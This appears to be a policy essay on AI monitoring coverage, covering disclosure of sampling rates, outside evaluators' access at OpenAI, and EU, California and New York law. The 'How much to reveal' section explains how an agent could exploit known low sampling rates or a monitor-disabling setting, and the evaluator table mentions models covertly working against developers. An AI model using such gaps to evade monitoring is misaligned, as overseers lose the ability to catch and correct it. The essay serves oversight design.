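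thezvi wasn't sure that the proposal would be enough, but judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that full implementation would put the field "miles ahead" of where it was. That seems fair, provided that the dissent reports are as frank as the name suggests. Outsiders can't tell, because the proposal promises to publish the results of investigations into serious incidents but doesn't appear to promise the safety cases themselves.

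On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the whole industry limit how capable its models may become until developers have shown adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common benchmarks. Perplexity might help to show when a model has reached the limit, but it can't show whether anyone is monitoring the model. To show that, companies would need to agree on a definition of monitoring coverage. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which would be an obvious group to write that definition.

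### How much to reveal

Publishing exact coverage figures could also help an attacker. If a company disclosed that it samples only 0.2% of the activity on one surface, a person or a future model could use that figure to act where detection is less likely.

Some details are more dangerous to publish than others. If a company samples transcripts at random, an agent that knows the rate still can't tell whether the monitor will read a given transcript. But anyone who knows about a setting that switches the monitor off can use it every time. So a company can usually publish its rates and withhold the details of specific gaps until it has closed them.

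Publishing a very low rate, such as 0.2%, invites misconduct even when the selection is random, because any given case is unlikely to be checked. But outsiders most need to know about rates this low. As a compromise, a developer could publish its break-even coverage and whether the measured figure is above it, and give the exact figure to an outside reviewer. The invented developer would publish only that it needs 85.5% coverage and whether its audit found at least that much.

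Redaction is the easiest way to protect the details, but readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a minor gap or one that defeats the argument. Confidential review solves part of this problem, because the reviewer can say whether the missing text would change the conclusion. METR did this for some of Anthropic's reports, but it could do little to check coverage from documents alone.

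Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a time, so in principle they can examine the logs themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

| Organisation | What it will assess |
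|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developers covertly, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What models' internal activity reveals during training |

Apollo's work comes closest to testing an oversight assumption. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of the claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The strength of the evidence for that claim depends on how much internal use was monitored. Apollo will see the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but it can't tell from flags alone what went unmonitored. For that, it would also need an independent list of runs, such as the one Control Room could supply.

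Under the publication rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

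The assessors have much less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

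The restrictions on conversation matter more for coverage than they might seem to, because the gaps at Anthropic were on platforms and clusters missing from its official account of monitoring. An engineer who runs agents from a private script is more likely to mention it over lunch than in an approved interview. thezvi's main complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A broader METR assessment of the monitors might check some of this, but the two organisations have agreed to it only provisionally and haven't settled its scope.

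### What the law requires

The laws in force require developers to describe how they manage risk, but they don't ask what share of agents' activity is monitored.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. A developer that relies on monitoring ought to list a fall in coverage among those conditions, although the code doesn't name it. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market, so it is less clear how far it applies to models used only inside the company.

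California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that risk. They may redact what they publish for security reasons, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes a similar approach, comes into force on 1 January 2027.

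OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the Californian law and the EU code. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to those it uses internally. For internal models, OpenAI is concerned with the risks from models that circumvent oversight. A developer could comply with such rules by carefully describing its monitors without disclosing how much they read.

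California's penalties may even discourage developers from making precise commitments. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that promised to monitor 95% of its agents' activity and managed 90% would be easier to fine than one that promised "appropriate monitoring". If the law required every large developer to report its measured coverage for each surface, whatever the figure, a company would lose the advantage of making a vague promise.
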